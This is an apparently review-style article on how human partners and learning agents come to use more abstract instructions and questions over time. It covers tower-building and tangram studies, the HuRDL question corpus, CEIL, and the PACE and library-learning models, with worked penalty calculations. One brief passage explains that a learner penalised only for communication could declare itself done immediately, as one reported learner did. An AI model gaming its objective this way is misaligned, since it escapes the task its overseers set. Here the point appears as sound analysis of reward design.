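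Architects made 78 gestures that showed a whole tower, for example by tracing its outline, but the share of time they spent on such gestures did not change significantly. They gestured more, however, when describing where a tower should go. In the first round, they gave the same information in both words and gestures for only 26 per cent of the time they spent on tower position. That share rose considerably by the last round, when half the architects repeated information this way. The increase was statistically reliable for position but not for orientation. The shape soon became familiar but the position changed every time, so it made sense to be brief about the shape and careful about the position. Two of the researchers coded the gestures together and settled disagreements by discussion, so there is no independent check on the coding.

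Architects also differed in how they said where a single brick should go. Eight of the 20 increasingly used vague words with a gesture ("here"), while four gestured less and eventually used only speech. An assistant that learned one of these habits from its first partner might do badly with the next.

### What happens to the questions?

Neither of these experiments shows what a builder would ask, because the online builders could not send messages and the laboratory builders could only send photographs. Earlier work had found that a builder's questions and pauses influence how the partner gives instructions, so Maeda and colleagues deliberately restricted the feedback. The results show that instructions become more abstract, but the builder's questions need not change in the same way. An architect might say "build the C" while the builder still has doubts about a single block.

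The matchers in the tangram experiment could speak freely, and Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs recorded how often they asked for help. The table shows the share of figure placements that involved each kind of exchange. In a basic exchange, the director names the figure and the matcher simply accepts it.

| Exchange | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
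| Basic exchange | 18% | 55% | 75% | 80% | 88% | 84% |
| Matcher asks the director to confirm an added detail ("kind of standing up?") | 37% | 12% | 8% | 6% | 1% | 2% |
| Matcher asks for more description | 36% | 12% | 8% | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Matcher offers a different description | 10% | 5% | 0% | 2% | 2% | 0% |

Requests for confirmation had nearly disappeared by the last round, when they occurred in 2 per cent of placements, or only two of the 96 made by eight pairs placing 12 figures each. Directors also checked less often that the matcher had found the right figure, doing so after 35 per cent of placements in the first round and 5 per cent in the last.

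The principle of least collaborative effort predicts this decline in questions, since a question wastes time once both partners know the answer. The decline doesn't show questions moving to a higher level. Every question was about one figure or part of one, and the last round had too few questions to compare with earlier rounds. If anything, the matchers' boldest contributions, in which they proposed their own description of the figure, also became rarer.

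### Questions from people who are learning a task

The spacecraft study described earlier is a richer source of questions. Its 22 conversations form the Human-Robot Dialogue Learning (HuRDL) corpus, which contains 13 hours of interaction and 760 questions among 1,122 participant utterances. *How Should Agents Ask Questions For Situated Learning?* (Gervits, Roque and colleagues, 2021) describes the corpus and classifies the questions by topic. The following table groups these categories.

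| Subject of the question | Share of all utterances | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Checking a guess about which object is meant | 14.8% | "The green one?" |
| Finding, describing, identifying or naming an object | 30.3% | "What color is it?" |
| Checking an action | 4.0% | "Does the block go in the locker?" |
| Learning a procedure | 11.2% | "How do I open lockers?" |
| Finding out the goal or next task | 9.1% | "What's next?" |

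About two-thirds of the questions were about objects, because the task used unfamiliar tools that varied in colour, shape, size and markings. Answers to questions about procedures and goals apply to more behaviour. An answer to "How do I open lockers?" can help with several later errands, while an answer to "The green one?" settles only which tool to pick up now. People in this study asked questions at several levels of abstraction within the same half-hour or so.

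The ten people who received instructions from the commander needed an average of 1.72 questions to work out which object the commander meant, although Gervits and colleagues had expected about three. Those who asked a larger share of questions about location tended to score worse on the task, with a correlation of −0.72. The experimenter who played the commander did not know where the objects were, so "Where is it?" usually got no useful answer. So a learner has to consider what its teacher knows as well as what it needs to find out.

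The level of the commander's instructions had no significant effect on how accurately people placed the tools or how many questions they asked. Whether the commander or the participant took the lead also made no significant difference to the number of questions, the score or the time taken. It did change what people asked about. When participants took the lead, questions increased at both the high and low ends of the task hierarchy.

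Gervits and colleagues did not analyse how questions change with experience, although each participant dealt with six tools in turn, so questions about the first tool could be compared with those about the last. The task also gave people little reason to develop names for larger units, because each tool was different and went in its own place.

### Questions become more specific within one misunderstanding

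In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) studied how people ask for clarification in informal conversation. They used about 48 hours of recordings in 12 languages from five continents, including Mandarin, Siwu in Ghana and Argentine Sign Language. They found 2,053 cases in which one person signalled trouble with what another had just said, or about one every 1.4 minutes.

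Nearly all the requests were of three types, which occurred in every language. An open request ("Huh?") does not identify the problem. A restricted request ("Who?") asks about one part of the remark. A restricted offer ("She had a boy?") proposes an interpretation for the other person to confirm, as a learning agent might. From the first type to the last, the requests become longer and the answers shorter, so a person who makes an offer takes over some of the other person's work.

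Dingemanse and colleagues found that people tend to make the most specific clarification request they can. A purely selfish listener would always make an open request, such as "Huh?", and leave the speaker to repeat everything. People mostly did this when they had a good reason. The estimated probability of an open request was 39 per cent under ordinary conditions, 78 per cent when there was noise and 76 per cent when the listener was busy with something else. On average, the request and the answer together were only about as long as the remark that caused the trouble. This held in all 12 languages and fits the principle of least collaborative effort.

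When the first request did not solve the problem, people usually became more specific. After a failed open request, the next one was also open only about 17 per cent of the time. For example, someone may first say "Huh?", catch most of the sentence when it is repeated, and then ask "Who?"

People can ask for confirmation of a single step or of a whole task, so a more specific request is not necessarily a more abstract one. Dingemanse and colleagues did not measure how much behaviour each request covered, so we cannot infer anything about movement up a task hierarchy from the shift from "Huh?" to "Who?". That shift also happens within a single misunderstanding, often within seconds. The people recorded were relatives and friends who had known each other for years, and the study did not follow them from their first conversations to later ones.

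## How can a learner come to confirm intentions instead of single actions?

Researchers can check whether a simulated learner's questions become more abstract as it learns, because they have a full record of its past exchanges, which they rarely have for human partners. Zheng and colleagues did this in the pork experiment, with a method they call Communication-Efficient Interactive Learning (CEIL). The learner can either name an intention for the teacher to confirm or correct, or carry one out for the teacher to score. Each exchange carries a penalty, and the learner tries to keep the total low. It is not told which intentions are more abstract than others.

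CEIL grew out of an earlier system whose learner could ask for easier tasks but did not learn from the answers.

### Asking for an easier task

*A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information* (Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé, 2021) gives the example of a household robot that has to find a new rice cooker. The robot has no knowledge of rice cookers, but it can find its way to familiar places. If it asks where the rice cooker is and a person answers that it is in the kitchen, near the sink, the robot may be able to find it without further help.

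Their learner has two policies. The execution policy, which the researchers train beforehand, chooses each move. The intention policy decides when to move and when to ask, and it has five options:

- CUR requests a fuller description of the learner's current location.
- GOAL requests a fuller description of the goal.
- SUB requests a subgoal, an easier goal on the way to the current one.
- DO makes the move that the execution policy rates highest.
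- DONE declares the current goal reached.

The learner keeps its goals on a stack, a list in which only the top item is active. SUB puts a new goal on top. DONE removes the top goal, so the learner returns to the one below. The episode ends when the learner declares the main goal reached.

The learner learns its intention policy by trial and error. In the main experiment, the penalty was 0.01 for each move or request, and the remaining distance for stopping short of the goal. Nguyen and colleagues preferred trial and error to imitating human questions because people and machines lack different information. For example, a robot with poor vision may well need to ask what objects are nearby, which a person seldom needs to ask.

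The experiment used maps of house interiors, in which the learner had to find objects such as a mug in a kitchen. A program played the human assistant. It had access to the shortest route and set subgoals about halfway along it, up to a maximum distance. To imitate the move from a simulator to a real home, the researchers gave the learner poorer descriptions of places than in earlier training, so it had to ask for the full ones. The table shows how often the learner reached the goal.

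| Help available | New starting room | New kind of object | New house |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 43.4% | 16.4% | 3.0% |
| Full descriptions throughout, no subgoals | 97.8% | 81.7% | 9.4% |
| As many requests of each kind as the trained learner makes, at random moments | 78.8% | 68.5% | 12.7% |
| Requests that the learner has learned to make | 85.8% | 78.2% | 19.8% |
| Learned requests, with a learner that never fails a subgoal | 94.3% | 95.1% | 92.6% |

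In unfamiliar houses, asking raised the success rate from 3.0 to 19.8 per cent, about twice the rate with full descriptions alone. Subgoals therefore accounted for much of the gain there, and good timing added about seven percentage points. The learner asked about the goal once, at the start, and requested subgoals mainly in the middle of an episode, "only after attempting main goal for a while" in the words of the conference slides by Nguyen and colleagues.

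Even with this help, the learner failed four out of five attempts in unfamiliar houses. A learner that always completed its subgoals would have succeeded more than nine times out of ten, so the main weakness was probably in acting on the answers. On a separate set of tasks, letting the learner request smaller subgoals within a subgoal raised success in unfamiliar houses from 21.6 to 33.5 per cent. When the learner started in new rooms, however, success fell from 86.9 to 83.2 per cent, because it gave up some useful questions about its location to request more subgoals.

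These questions move down the task hierarchy. The learner starts with the whole task and asks for a smaller piece of it when it gets stuck. Because its execution policy never changes, it will need the same piece again next time. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that if the learner also learned from the answers, it would go on to request and master harder tasks.

### Proposing or executing

CEIL adds that learning. Its learner also proposes a subgoal and waits for the teacher to confirm or reject it, whereas the earlier learner asked the teacher to provide one.

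At the start of an episode, the stack holds only the main task. The learner considers the state and the intention on top of the stack, and then does one of three things:

1. It names another intention as the next part of the current one. The teacher replies with the correct intention, or simply confirms the learner's. The intention that the learner named goes on top of the stack, and nothing changes in the world.
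2. It chooses [done], which means that it proposes to drop the current intention. The teacher confirms or corrects this too, and the intention comes off the stack.
3. It chooses [do] and carries out the current intention with primitive actions until it decides to stop. The teacher scores the attempt, and the intention comes off the stack whether or not the attempt succeeded.

When the stack is empty, the episode ends and the learner updates its policy. Both older training methods are special cases of this procedure. A learner that only makes proposals is doing imitation learning, and one that only chooses [do] is doing reinforcement learning with a score at the end.

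This made-up episode illustrates the procedure. Halfway through its training, the learner can make a stone pickaxe, mine coal once it has the pickaxe, and hit a pig, but it cannot yet combine these skills. As in the paper's shorthand, getting coal and then hitting the pig counts as baking pork. The penalties, taken from Zheng and colleagues, are 0.01 for a correct proposal, 0.05 for an incorrect one and 0.20 for a score.

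| Step | Stack (current intention last) | Learner's choice | Feedback | Cost |
|---:|---|---|---|---:|
| 1 | bake pork | "get coal" | Confirmed | 0.01 |
| 2 | bake pork, get coal | "make stone pickaxe" | Confirmed | 0.01 |
| 3 | bake pork, get coal, make stone pickaxe | [do] | Score for the pickaxe | 0.20 |
| 4 | bake pork, get coal | [do] | Score for the coal | 0.20 |
| 5 | bake pork | "hit pig" | Confirmed | 0.01 |
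| 6 | bake pork, hit pig | [do] | Score for the pig | 0.20 |
| 7 | bake pork | [done] | Confirmed | 0.01 |

The episode's total penalty is 0.64. A beginner that split the same work into ten small errands, proposing each one correctly and then executing it, would incur a penalty of about 2.10. An expert would choose [do] in step 1 and incur a penalty of 0.20.

With these penalties, one execution counts as much as twenty correct proposals. The learner therefore lowers its total penalty only a little by talking less and a lot by executing less often. It can execute less often only if each execution covers more of the task, which pushes it towards abstraction.

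Suppose the learner says "get iron" in step 1, and the teacher replies "get coal". A human apprentice would switch to coal. In the algorithm as published, "get iron" still goes on the stack, because the memory stores the learner's own proposals. The learner uses the correction to update its policy, which affects what it says in later episodes. Continuing with iron wastes part of the current episode, but it lets the teacher correct the learner in situations that the learner's own mistakes lead to, as in DAgger.

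### Effort over a whole course of lessons

Zheng and colleagues define the goal over the whole of training because reducing the teacher's effort per episode can increase the total if the learner then needs many more episodes. For example, a learner that requires 0.20 units of effort per episode for 10,000 episodes uses 2,000 units in total, while one that averages 0.60 but finishes in 1,000 episodes uses only 600.

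Let *c*(*s*, *i*, *u*) be the cost of choosing *u* in state *s* with current intention *i*, and let *C*(τ) be the sum of these costs over an episode τ. If the learner needs *N* episodes before it stops making errors, its long-term communication effort is

*J*(π_1) = E[*C*(τ_1) + *C*(τ_2) + … + *C*(τ_*N*)]

Here π_1 is the policy the learner will use in the next episode, and E is the average over everything that might happen.

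The learner cannot calculate this quantity, because it would have to foresee all its future lessons and what it would learn from them. Zheng and colleagues split the sum in two. The cost of the next episode, E[*C*(τ_1)], is something that reinforcement learning can reduce directly, and they call it *J*_com. They can't reduce the remaining terms directly, but they can try to make the list shorter by lowering *N*. For this they use the task error, *J*_err, which reflects how many incorrect intentions the learner proposes and how badly its executions score. A learner that makes fewer errors now should need fewer episodes to eliminate them. Each update therefore tries to achieve

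*J*_com(π_1) + *J*_err(π_1) < *J*_com(π_0) + *J*_err(π_0)

where π_0 is the policy before the update.

The link between current errors and later learning is a rule of thumb that, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, may not always hold. A learner that proposes only small, familiar subtasks makes few errors but gets no closer to managing the whole task. The cost of the next episode counteracts this, because an episode made up of many small subtasks has a high cost.

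If a designer kept only the task error, the learner would have little reason to move beyond small intentions, since it can execute those accurately. Zheng and colleagues expect that if the designer kept only the cost of the next episode, the learner would soon choose [do] at the start of every episode and attempt the whole task at once. The teacher would then do very little per episode, but training would take far longer, because the learner gets little information from a single score.

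Their penalties seem to let a learner lose even less by quitting immediately. If it chose [done] in the first step, it would lose 0.05 for an incorrect proposal, empty its stack and end the episode. In the house experiment, when Nguyen and colleagues raised the penalty for every move and request to 0.5, the learner similarly declared itself done in the first step of every task and never succeeded.

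### How feedback changes the learner

The CEIL learner estimates a value *Q*(*s*, *u*; *i*) for each choice *u* in state *s* with current intention *i*, and picks the choice with the highest value. This value is the total reward the learner expects from then on, where the reward *r* for each choice is the negative of its communication cost. After each episode, the learner adjusts the values with three kinds of update.

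Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, makes the values consistent with one another. The value of a choice should equal its immediate reward plus the value of the best choice that follows. The update reduces the average of

(*Q*(*s*, *u*; *i*) − (*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *u*′; *i*′)))²

where *s*′ and *i*′ are the next state and intention, and the maximum is over the next choices *u*′. In step 6 of the episode above, [do] costs 0.20 and leaves only a [done] that costs 0.01. Leaving aside the discount γ, its value should be −0.21. If the current estimate is −0.50, the update raises it.

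The teacher's corrections enter through a margin loss. Let *v* be the correct intention, and let *w* be the choice with the highest value among the alternatives, leaving out [do]. The update reduces the average of

max(0, λ + *Q*(*s*, *w*; *i*) − *Q*(*s*, *v*; *i*))

which is zero only when the correct intention leads every alternative by at least the margin λ. For example, if λ is 0.10, "get iron" has a value of −0.60 and "get coal" has −0.65, the loss is 0.15. The update then raises the value of "get coal" and lowers that of "get iron" until "get coal" is 0.10 ahead.

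For executions, the learner treats the primitive actions it has just taken as correct and applies the same margin loss, multiplied by the teacher's score. It therefore imitates its own attempts more strongly when they score higher, and the teacher doesn't have to identify the correct actions.

The margin loss keeps the learner from choosing [done] too early to limit its penalties, since a premature [done] is one of the alternatives that the loss pushes down. It is less clear what stops the learner from executing before it is ready. The reward includes only penalties for communication, so executing the main task at once always incurs a penalty of 0.20, whether it succeeds or fails. The margin loss also leaves out [do]. The learner evidently did hold back in the experiments, perhaps because the corrections raise the value of a good proposal above that of [do], or because the score enters the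 calculation in a way the equations do not show.

### When is one confirmation enough?

A learner deciding when to stop checking small steps needs to weigh the effort it would save against how much harm a failure would do. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose an intention covers 12 primitive actions. Each confirmation carries a penalty of 1, and a failed execution carries a penalty of 30 for undoing the damage and starting again. A learner that confirms every action always succeeds, with a total penalty of 12. A learner that confirms only the intention incurs a penalty of 1, plus another 30 if it fails. If *p* is its chance of executing the intention correctly, its expected penalty is 1 + 30(1 − *p*), which is less than 12 once *p* exceeds 19/30, or about 63 per cent.

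That standard applies to all twelve actions together, so the learner has to get each action right about 96 per cent of the time if its mistakes are independent.

More generally, for an intention of *n* actions and a failure penalty of *F*, the single confirmation is better when *p* is greater than 1 − (*n* − 1)/*F*. The table lists this threshold for a few cases.

| Actions covered | Failure costs 15 | Failure costs 30 | Failure costs 60 |
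|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| 12 | 27% | 63% | 82% |
| 24 | Always cheaper | 23% | 62% |

If the penalty for failure is fixed, longer intentions need less reliable execution, because one confirmation replaces more questions. In practice, the penalty usually grows with length, because a longer attempt leaves more to undo. If the intention doubles from 12 actions to 24 and the penalty doubles from 30 to 60, the required chance of success hardly changes. To reach the same chance over 24 actions, the learner has to be about 98 per cent accurate at each step instead of 96. It therefore makes sense to confirm short intentions first and move on to longer ones as execution improves.

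### Three simulated teachers

Zheng and colleagues built three teachers that differ in how they choose between the valid corrections for a mistake.

The top-down teacher always gives the most abstract valid correction, which the paper describes as the usual assumption in hierarchical learning. The other two choose at random but favour corrections that the learner should find easy to understand, as a considerate human partner might. The language-based teacher tries to match the level of the learner's proposal. It weights each correction by the inverse of the difference between the number of actions the correction takes and the number the proposal would take. The performance-based teacher tracks how often the learner succeeds at each intention and weights the corrections by these success rates.

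Suppose the learner proposes "get iron", which would take 20 actions. The action counts and success rates in this example are invented. The last three columns show the resulting chance that each teacher gives each correction.

| Correction | Actions | Learner's success rate | Top-down | Language-based | Performance-based |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "get coal" | 30 | 10% | 100% | 15% | 8% |
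| "make stone pickaxe" | 18 | 30% | 0% | 75% | 23% |
| "get stone" | 4 | 90% | 0% | 9% | 69% |

Once the learner succeeds 90 per cent of the time with each of the three corrections, the performance-based teacher stops favouring small steps and picks each correction equally often. The language-based teacher uses whatever level of abstraction the learner chooses. With both teachers, any persistent move towards abstraction therefore has to come from the learner.

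### Learning to bake pork

Zheng and colleagues compared CEIL with four other learners. Two had only one level of language: an imitation learner that used DAgger and a reinforcement learner that used Q-learning. The third, a hierarchical imitation learner, could also propose intentions. The fourth was an active version of the third. It predicted whether it would succeed at an intention and used that prediction to decide when to execute it. It tried to reduce its errors but had no incentive to save effort.

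Each learner began with random settings and could make up to three million requests for feedback. The researchers then measured how often it baked pork on maps it had not seen. The two single-level learners never reached a high success rate. With the top-down teacher, CEIL and hierarchical imitation reached about the same final success rate. CEIL got to 70 per cent after just over 600,000 requests, while hierarchical imitation needed 1.5 million. With the performance-based teacher, CEIL's final success rate was about ten percentage points higher.

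Four runs per method are too few to show whether a ten-point difference is real. The difference in speed is less likely to be luck, since hierarchical imitation needed more than twice as many requests. However, the number of requests is an imperfect measure of a teacher's effort. Under the paper's own weighting, scoring an execution takes twenty times as much effort as confirming a proposal, but the comparison counts each as one request. If the methods use different mixtures of the two, measuring effort instead of requests could change the ranking.

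Zheng and colleagues also tested how well the learners adapted. They first trained CEIL and the two hierarchical learners to the same success rate on baking pork. They then gave each one 10,000 further requests to adapt to new maps or to learn one of two new tasks, baking beef or smelting silver. These tests used only the performance-based teacher. CEIL did best in all of them, but its lead was small on the new maps and on beef. On silver, its success rate was more than 20 percentage points higher than that of either hierarchical learner.

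Smelting silver requires many new skills, while the other tests mostly require the learner to improve old ones. Zheng and colleagues were somewhat surprised that CEIL generalised better, since saving effort does not directly reward generalisation. CEIL may have done better because it had practised executing larger intentions and could reuse them whole when a new task shared subtasks with the old one. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

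### Did the proposals become more abstract?

The researchers sorted the learners' proposals into four groups by distance from the root of the task tree. After two million requests with the performance-based teacher, almost 90 per cent of CEIL's proposals were in the most abstract group. The active hierarchical learner's share was 20 per cent, and ordinary hierarchical imitation made no proposals in that group. All three moved towards more abstract proposals during training, but CEIL moved furthest.

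CEIL's proposals did not necessarily cover four or five times as much behaviour. Distance from the root is only a rough guide to the number of actions an intention covers, and small intentions make up more of the count because a learner needs more of them to do the same work. If one proposal in five covers 17 actions and the other four cover 4 each, only 20 per cent of the proposals are abstract, but they account for just over half of the behaviour. The active learner may therefore have handled more of its task at a high level than its 20 per cent suggests.

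The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of counting effort. Zheng and colleagues describe the active learner as a stripped-down CEIL that tries only to reduce errors, but it also decides differently when to execute. They ran a cleaner test by leaving the effort of the next episode out of CEIL's calculations. This made no noticeable difference with the top-down teacher, but the learner became clearly less efficient with the other two teachers.

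This pattern makes sense because the top-down teacher already pushes the learner towards abstraction by correcting it with the most abstract intention available. A teacher that adapts to the learner's level doesn't provide this push. The results therefore support the claim that a learner needs its own motive to save effort, in order to become more abstract, only when it has an adaptive teacher.

All these results come from one grid world. The learner is given names and learns which ones it can use safely and when, but it cannot invent its own. Thomas and colleagues' system does introduce its own abstractions, but in a much simpler building game.

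### Could a person take the teacher's place?

If a person took five seconds to answer each request, 600,000 requests would take about 830 hours, or 21 working weeks, while the 10,000 requests in the adaptation tests would take about 14 hours. A program could therefore train the learner first, and a person could teach it their own tasks later. Nguyen and colleagues similarly suggested that their house-searching learner could practise with simulated people before working with real ones.

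Zheng and colleagues named tests with real people as a next step, but there seems to be no direct follow-up or replication so far. They posted the only version of the full paper in October 2023, and *Progressively Efficient Communication* dates from the same year. Work on related problems has continued. ML Anthology's bibliography page *Nguyen, Khanh Xuan* lists Nguyen as a co-author of a 2025 benchmark for agents that learn to coordinate with experts.

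Teachers could also give more informative corrections than CEIL allows. *Learning to Assemble Novel Structures with Unfamiliar Parts under Semantic Constraints* (2026) compares agents that learn to assemble objects from different kinds of feedback. One agent learns only the names of parts. Another also remembers individual corrections such as "use this instead of that", and the most capable version can use general rules that the teacher states in words. A CEIL correction resembles the individual kind, since it gives the right intention for one situation and leaves the learner to work out where else it applies. A human teacher would often prefer to state a general rule once, such as "you always need a pickaxe for coal".

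Human teachers also vary in what they know, while CEIL's simulated teachers recognise every intention and never give a wrong answer. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) tested how well people could act on requests for help with a robot's failures. When language models wrote the requests, experts' success rate was 16.4 percentage points higher than novices', although both groups received the same wording. Experts also did better when people wrote the requests, even though the researchers had told the writers what their listeners might not know. A proposal such as "make stone pickaxe" could cause similar trouble, because it saves effort only if the teacher knows what a stone pickaxe is for. CEIL's estimate of the teacher's effort depends on whether the learner's proposal is correct, not on whether the teacher understands it.

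## Where does a vocabulary for larger units come from?

CEIL's learner starts with a ready-made list of intentions. Partners on a new task may have no agreed names for the units they need, as with the block towers in the experiments on human pairs. One partner then has to notice a recurring group of actions, name it, and use the name before the other can be sure what it means. Several research groups have written programs that do some or all of this, mostly for the same building game.

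### Which pieces deserve a name?

After their experiment, McCarthy and colleagues simulated an architect and a builder. Each agent represents a scene as a program, a list of commands such as "place a horizontal block" or "move the hand to the right". The starting commands can describe any tower. After each trial, the agents may add a group of commands to their library as a single new command. This method, called library learning, searches a set of programs for recurring pieces. It comes from earlier research on software that learns to write programs.

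A larger library makes programs shorter, but the agents then have more commands to keep track of. McCarthy and colleagues weigh one against the other with the formula

*P*(library | scenes) ∝ exp(−*w* × size) × exp(−*MDL*_1) × … × exp(−*MDL*_*N*)

Here, size is the number of commands in the library, and *MDL*_*n* is the minimum description length of scene *n*, meaning the length of the shortest program that builds it from those commands. The most probable library is therefore the one that minimizes *w* × size plus the total length of these programs. If *w* is zero, the best library is a list of every scene so far, whereas a very large *w* keeps the library from ever growing.

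Suppose the towers look like a C, an L and an upside-down U, each made of four blocks, and every scene shows two of the towers. The table counts one command per block or named tower and ignores hand movements. The last two rows add a penalty for each new name, using two of the values of *w* that McCarthy and colleagues tried.

| Scene | No new names | "C" named | "C" and "L" named | All three named |
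|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| C beside L | 8 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| C beside U | 8 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| L beside U | 8 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| All commands | 24 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| With a penalty of 3.2 per name | 24.0 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 15.6 |
| With a penalty of 9.6 per name | 24.0 | 27.6 | 31.2 | 34.8 |

Naming the C saves three commands each time it appears, so it saves six in the first round. With the lower penalty, that makes the library with "C" about 16 times as probable as the one without it. With the higher penalty, the name isn't worth adding until after the second round, when the C has appeared four times and the saving is 12 commands. A penalty of 9.6 also considerably delayed the names for towers in the simulations.

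The simulated agents always named parts of towers before whole towers, which people rarely did. This may be because the C and the L share a pair of blocks, so after one trial with both towers, the pair has appeared twice and each tower only once. A higher penalty reduced the number of names for parts.

### When is a new name safe to use?

Having a unit in the library doesn't oblige the architect to mention it. McCarthy and colleagues' architect can usually write the same scene in several ways, and it scores each program *T* by

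*U* = (1 − β) × Σ ln *P*(builder understands each command) − β × (length of *T*)

The first term penalises commands that the builder might misunderstand. The second penalises length, and β sets the balance between them. The architect then picks a program at random, favouring those with higher scores.

To describe a scene of two towers, the architect can list eight blocks, which the builder is certain to understand, or use two names. For the names to score higher, the builder's chance of understanding each one must be above 72 per cent when β is 0.1, 28 per cent when β is 0.3, and 5 per cent when β is 0.5. When β is zero, length doesn't affect the score, so the names can never score higher than a list the builder is certain to understand.

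At first the architect treats every pairing of new words with new units as equally likely. It then watches what the builder places after each word and revises these probabilities. As it becomes more confident that the builder will understand, it uses the new words more often.

McCarthy and colleagues ran this simulation on the same sequences of towers that the 49 human pairs saw. With β above 0.5, nearly all the instructions about single blocks disappeared by the third round, although the shorter instructions caused more mistakes. With β at zero, the architect kept listing blocks. A value of 0.3 came closest to the human data. With β balancing accuracy and effort, the model reproduces the gradual change in people's language, but the researchers chose β to fit the data.

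The model also assumes that the architect and the builder add the same units to their libraries at the same time. The builder may not know which unit a word refers to, but it always has that unit. A human builder who hears "C" for the first time may never have thought of the four blocks it refers to as one thing. McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that people are likely to discover units at different times, and may discover some of them through language. The human architects in their study often referred back to earlier trials around the time they started naming towers, which the model doesn't do.

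Maeda and colleagues extended the model to speech and gesture. Their agents start with five larger units (three towers and two parts of towers), so the agents only have to agree on what to call them. Five names can be matched with five units in 120 ways, and each agent begins by considering them all equally likely. If an exchange settled one name for certain, 24 possibilities would remain, and settling a second would leave six. In practice the evidence is less conclusive, because the model allows for some error in both words and gestures.

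Describing a tower brick by brick takes six symbols (three bricks and three positions), but naming the whole tower and giving its position takes two. Over four rounds of simulation, the average number of symbols fell from six towards two. Maeda and colleagues kept each tower's position and orientation fixed in the simulation, which made the task easier than the one their human participants had done.

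They also gave words and gestures separate penalties, to represent the different habits that architects developed. An agent with a low penalty for gestures tends to say "here" and point, while one with a low penalty for words describes the position and stops gesturing. With penalties fitted to each group of architects, the simulation closely reproduced how both groups changed. The model can therefore represent either habit, but it can't predict which one a new partner will develop. Maeda and colleagues also state that the model doesn't explain how people acquire the larger units.

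### An architect that learns which names to use

In *Towards Learning Abstractions via Reinforcement Learning* (Jergéus, Karlsson Oinonen and colleagues, 2022), an architect learns its instructions by trial and error. It works on a six-by-six grid and begins with 12 messages, one for each position of a vertical or horizontal block. It earns a small reward for each block that matches part of the target and a larger one for completing the whole target. Both rewards shrink by 10 per cent with every message, so finishing three messages earlier makes the final reward about 37 per cent larger.

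Periodically, the architect searches its recent messages for long sequences that recur often and turns the best one into a new message. It then replays old examples with the new message in place of the sequence, so it does not have to learn the message's value from scratch.

The researchers tested this with the C, the L and the upside-down U in 11 different placements. Without new messages, the architect needed 350,000 rounds of training to build them all. It needed 160,000 when it could invent messages, and only 17,500 when it received suitable ones at the start, so messages helped much more when they were available early. The architect invented only two, one for the upside-down U near the beginning and one for the C near the end. These figures seem to come from single runs, and the builder understood every new message immediately and perfectly.

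PACE (Procedural Abstractions for Communicating Efficiently), a later system by Thomas and colleagues, removes that last assumption, so its builder has to learn what every message means, including those for the two basic blocks. The researchers also made the game larger by designing 31 letter-like shapes and pairing them in every possible way, which gave 961 scenes. They trained the agents on 930 of these and tested them on the other 31, which combined familiar shapes in new pairs.

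The architect keeps a table of programs for each training scene. At first there is one program per scene, a list of horizontal and vertical blocks. Training then repeats the following cycle:

1. For each scene, the architect selects a program from its table.
2. A neural network turns each instruction in the program into one of 30 possible messages. The builder's network receives the message and the current grid, and predicts what the grid should look like next.
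3. Both networks adjust to bring the prediction closer to the correct grid. The architect also updates its estimate of how well the builder understands that instruction.
4. After 40 passes through the scenes, the architect searches its preferred programs for the sequence of instructions that would shorten them most if it had a name. It adds this name to its language and the shorter programs to its table.

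The study is about names for shapes, so it assumes that the builder already knows where each piece goes.

### Why the architect doesn't always choose the shortest program

After the architect invents a name, the builder can learn it only if the architect uses it, but using it too soon causes mistakes. Thomas and colleagues treat this as a bandit problem, in which a gambler must choose which of several slot machines to play. The gambler has to try unfamiliar machines to learn what they pay, but each try gives up money that a familiar machine might have paid.

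The architect estimates a value *Q*(*a*) for each instruction *a*. After the builder responds, the estimate changes by

*Q*(*a*) ← *Q*(*a*) + α × (*r* − *Q*(*a*))

where *r* is 1 if the builder understood and 0 if it did not, and α is 0.5. The value of a program *p* with *l* instructions is

*Q*(*p*) = γ*Q*(*a*_1) × γ*Q*(*a*_2) × … × γ*Q*(*a*_*l*)

with γ at 0.99.

This rule discounts long programs in two ways. Each additional instruction multiplies the value by 0.99, even if the builder understands it perfectly. It also multiplies the value by *Q*(*a*), which is below 1 if the builder sometimes makes mistakes, so a longer program is more likely to go wrong.

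For example, if the builder always understands basic blocks, a program of eight blocks has a value of 0.99^8, or about 0.92. If one name replaces four of the blocks, five instructions remain, and the value is 0.99^5 (about 0.95) times the *Q*-value of the name. The shorter program is better only if that *Q*-value exceeds about 0.97. If the builder understands basic blocks only 98 per cent of the time, the name needs a *Q*-value of only about 0.90, because the builder could misunderstand any of the four instructions it replaces.

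A new name starts with a *Q*-value of zero, so the architect tries it only when it selects a program at random, which it does some of the time to keep exploring. (Thomas and colleagues give the probability of this as 1 − ε, where ε is 0.1. That would be 90 per cent, but they presumably mean 10 per cent.) Each success moves the *Q*-value halfway to 1, so a new name needs six successes in a row to pass 0.97, and one failure then cuts the value in half.

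Thomas and colleagues also tried starting new names at 1, which made the architect use them immediately. For a common piece they call the "tower", two stacked vertical blocks, this led to many more mistakes before the builder learned the name. Starting at 0 works better because the architect introduces the name gradually while still using the older program.

### Halving the length of the instructions

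Over 16 runs, the average program length fell from 9.95 instructions to 4.92. Programs stayed at about 10 instructions in a version that could not add names. The greedy version, which always chose the shortest program, ended up with even shorter programs than PACE, but its accuracy fell sharply because it used each new name before the builder had learned it.

In the final language, about 40 per cent of the instructions referred to whole letter shapes, about 20 per cent to parts of them, and the rest to basic blocks. PACE used names for parts much more than the human architects did. This may be because parts recur across many of its 31 shapes, whereas people saw only three towers and could name each one directly.

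In PACE, the agents kept some names in their final language, such as the one for a "tower", and abandoned others, such as the one for a shape like an H turned on its side. The tower was more than 20 times as common in the scenes, so the builder had more practice with it. The rotated H covered more blocks but came up too rarely for the builder to learn it reliably, and its low *Q*-value led the architect to return to the longer description.

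To find out what makes a name survive, Thomas and colleagues paused PACE at different stages and added candidate names one at a time. They let the agents train until their language settled, then checked whether the architect still used the name. When the language was small, the architect adopted almost any name. As the language grew, the architect increasingly rejected names that shortened instructions too little to justify an extra term, and eventually it stopped adding names.

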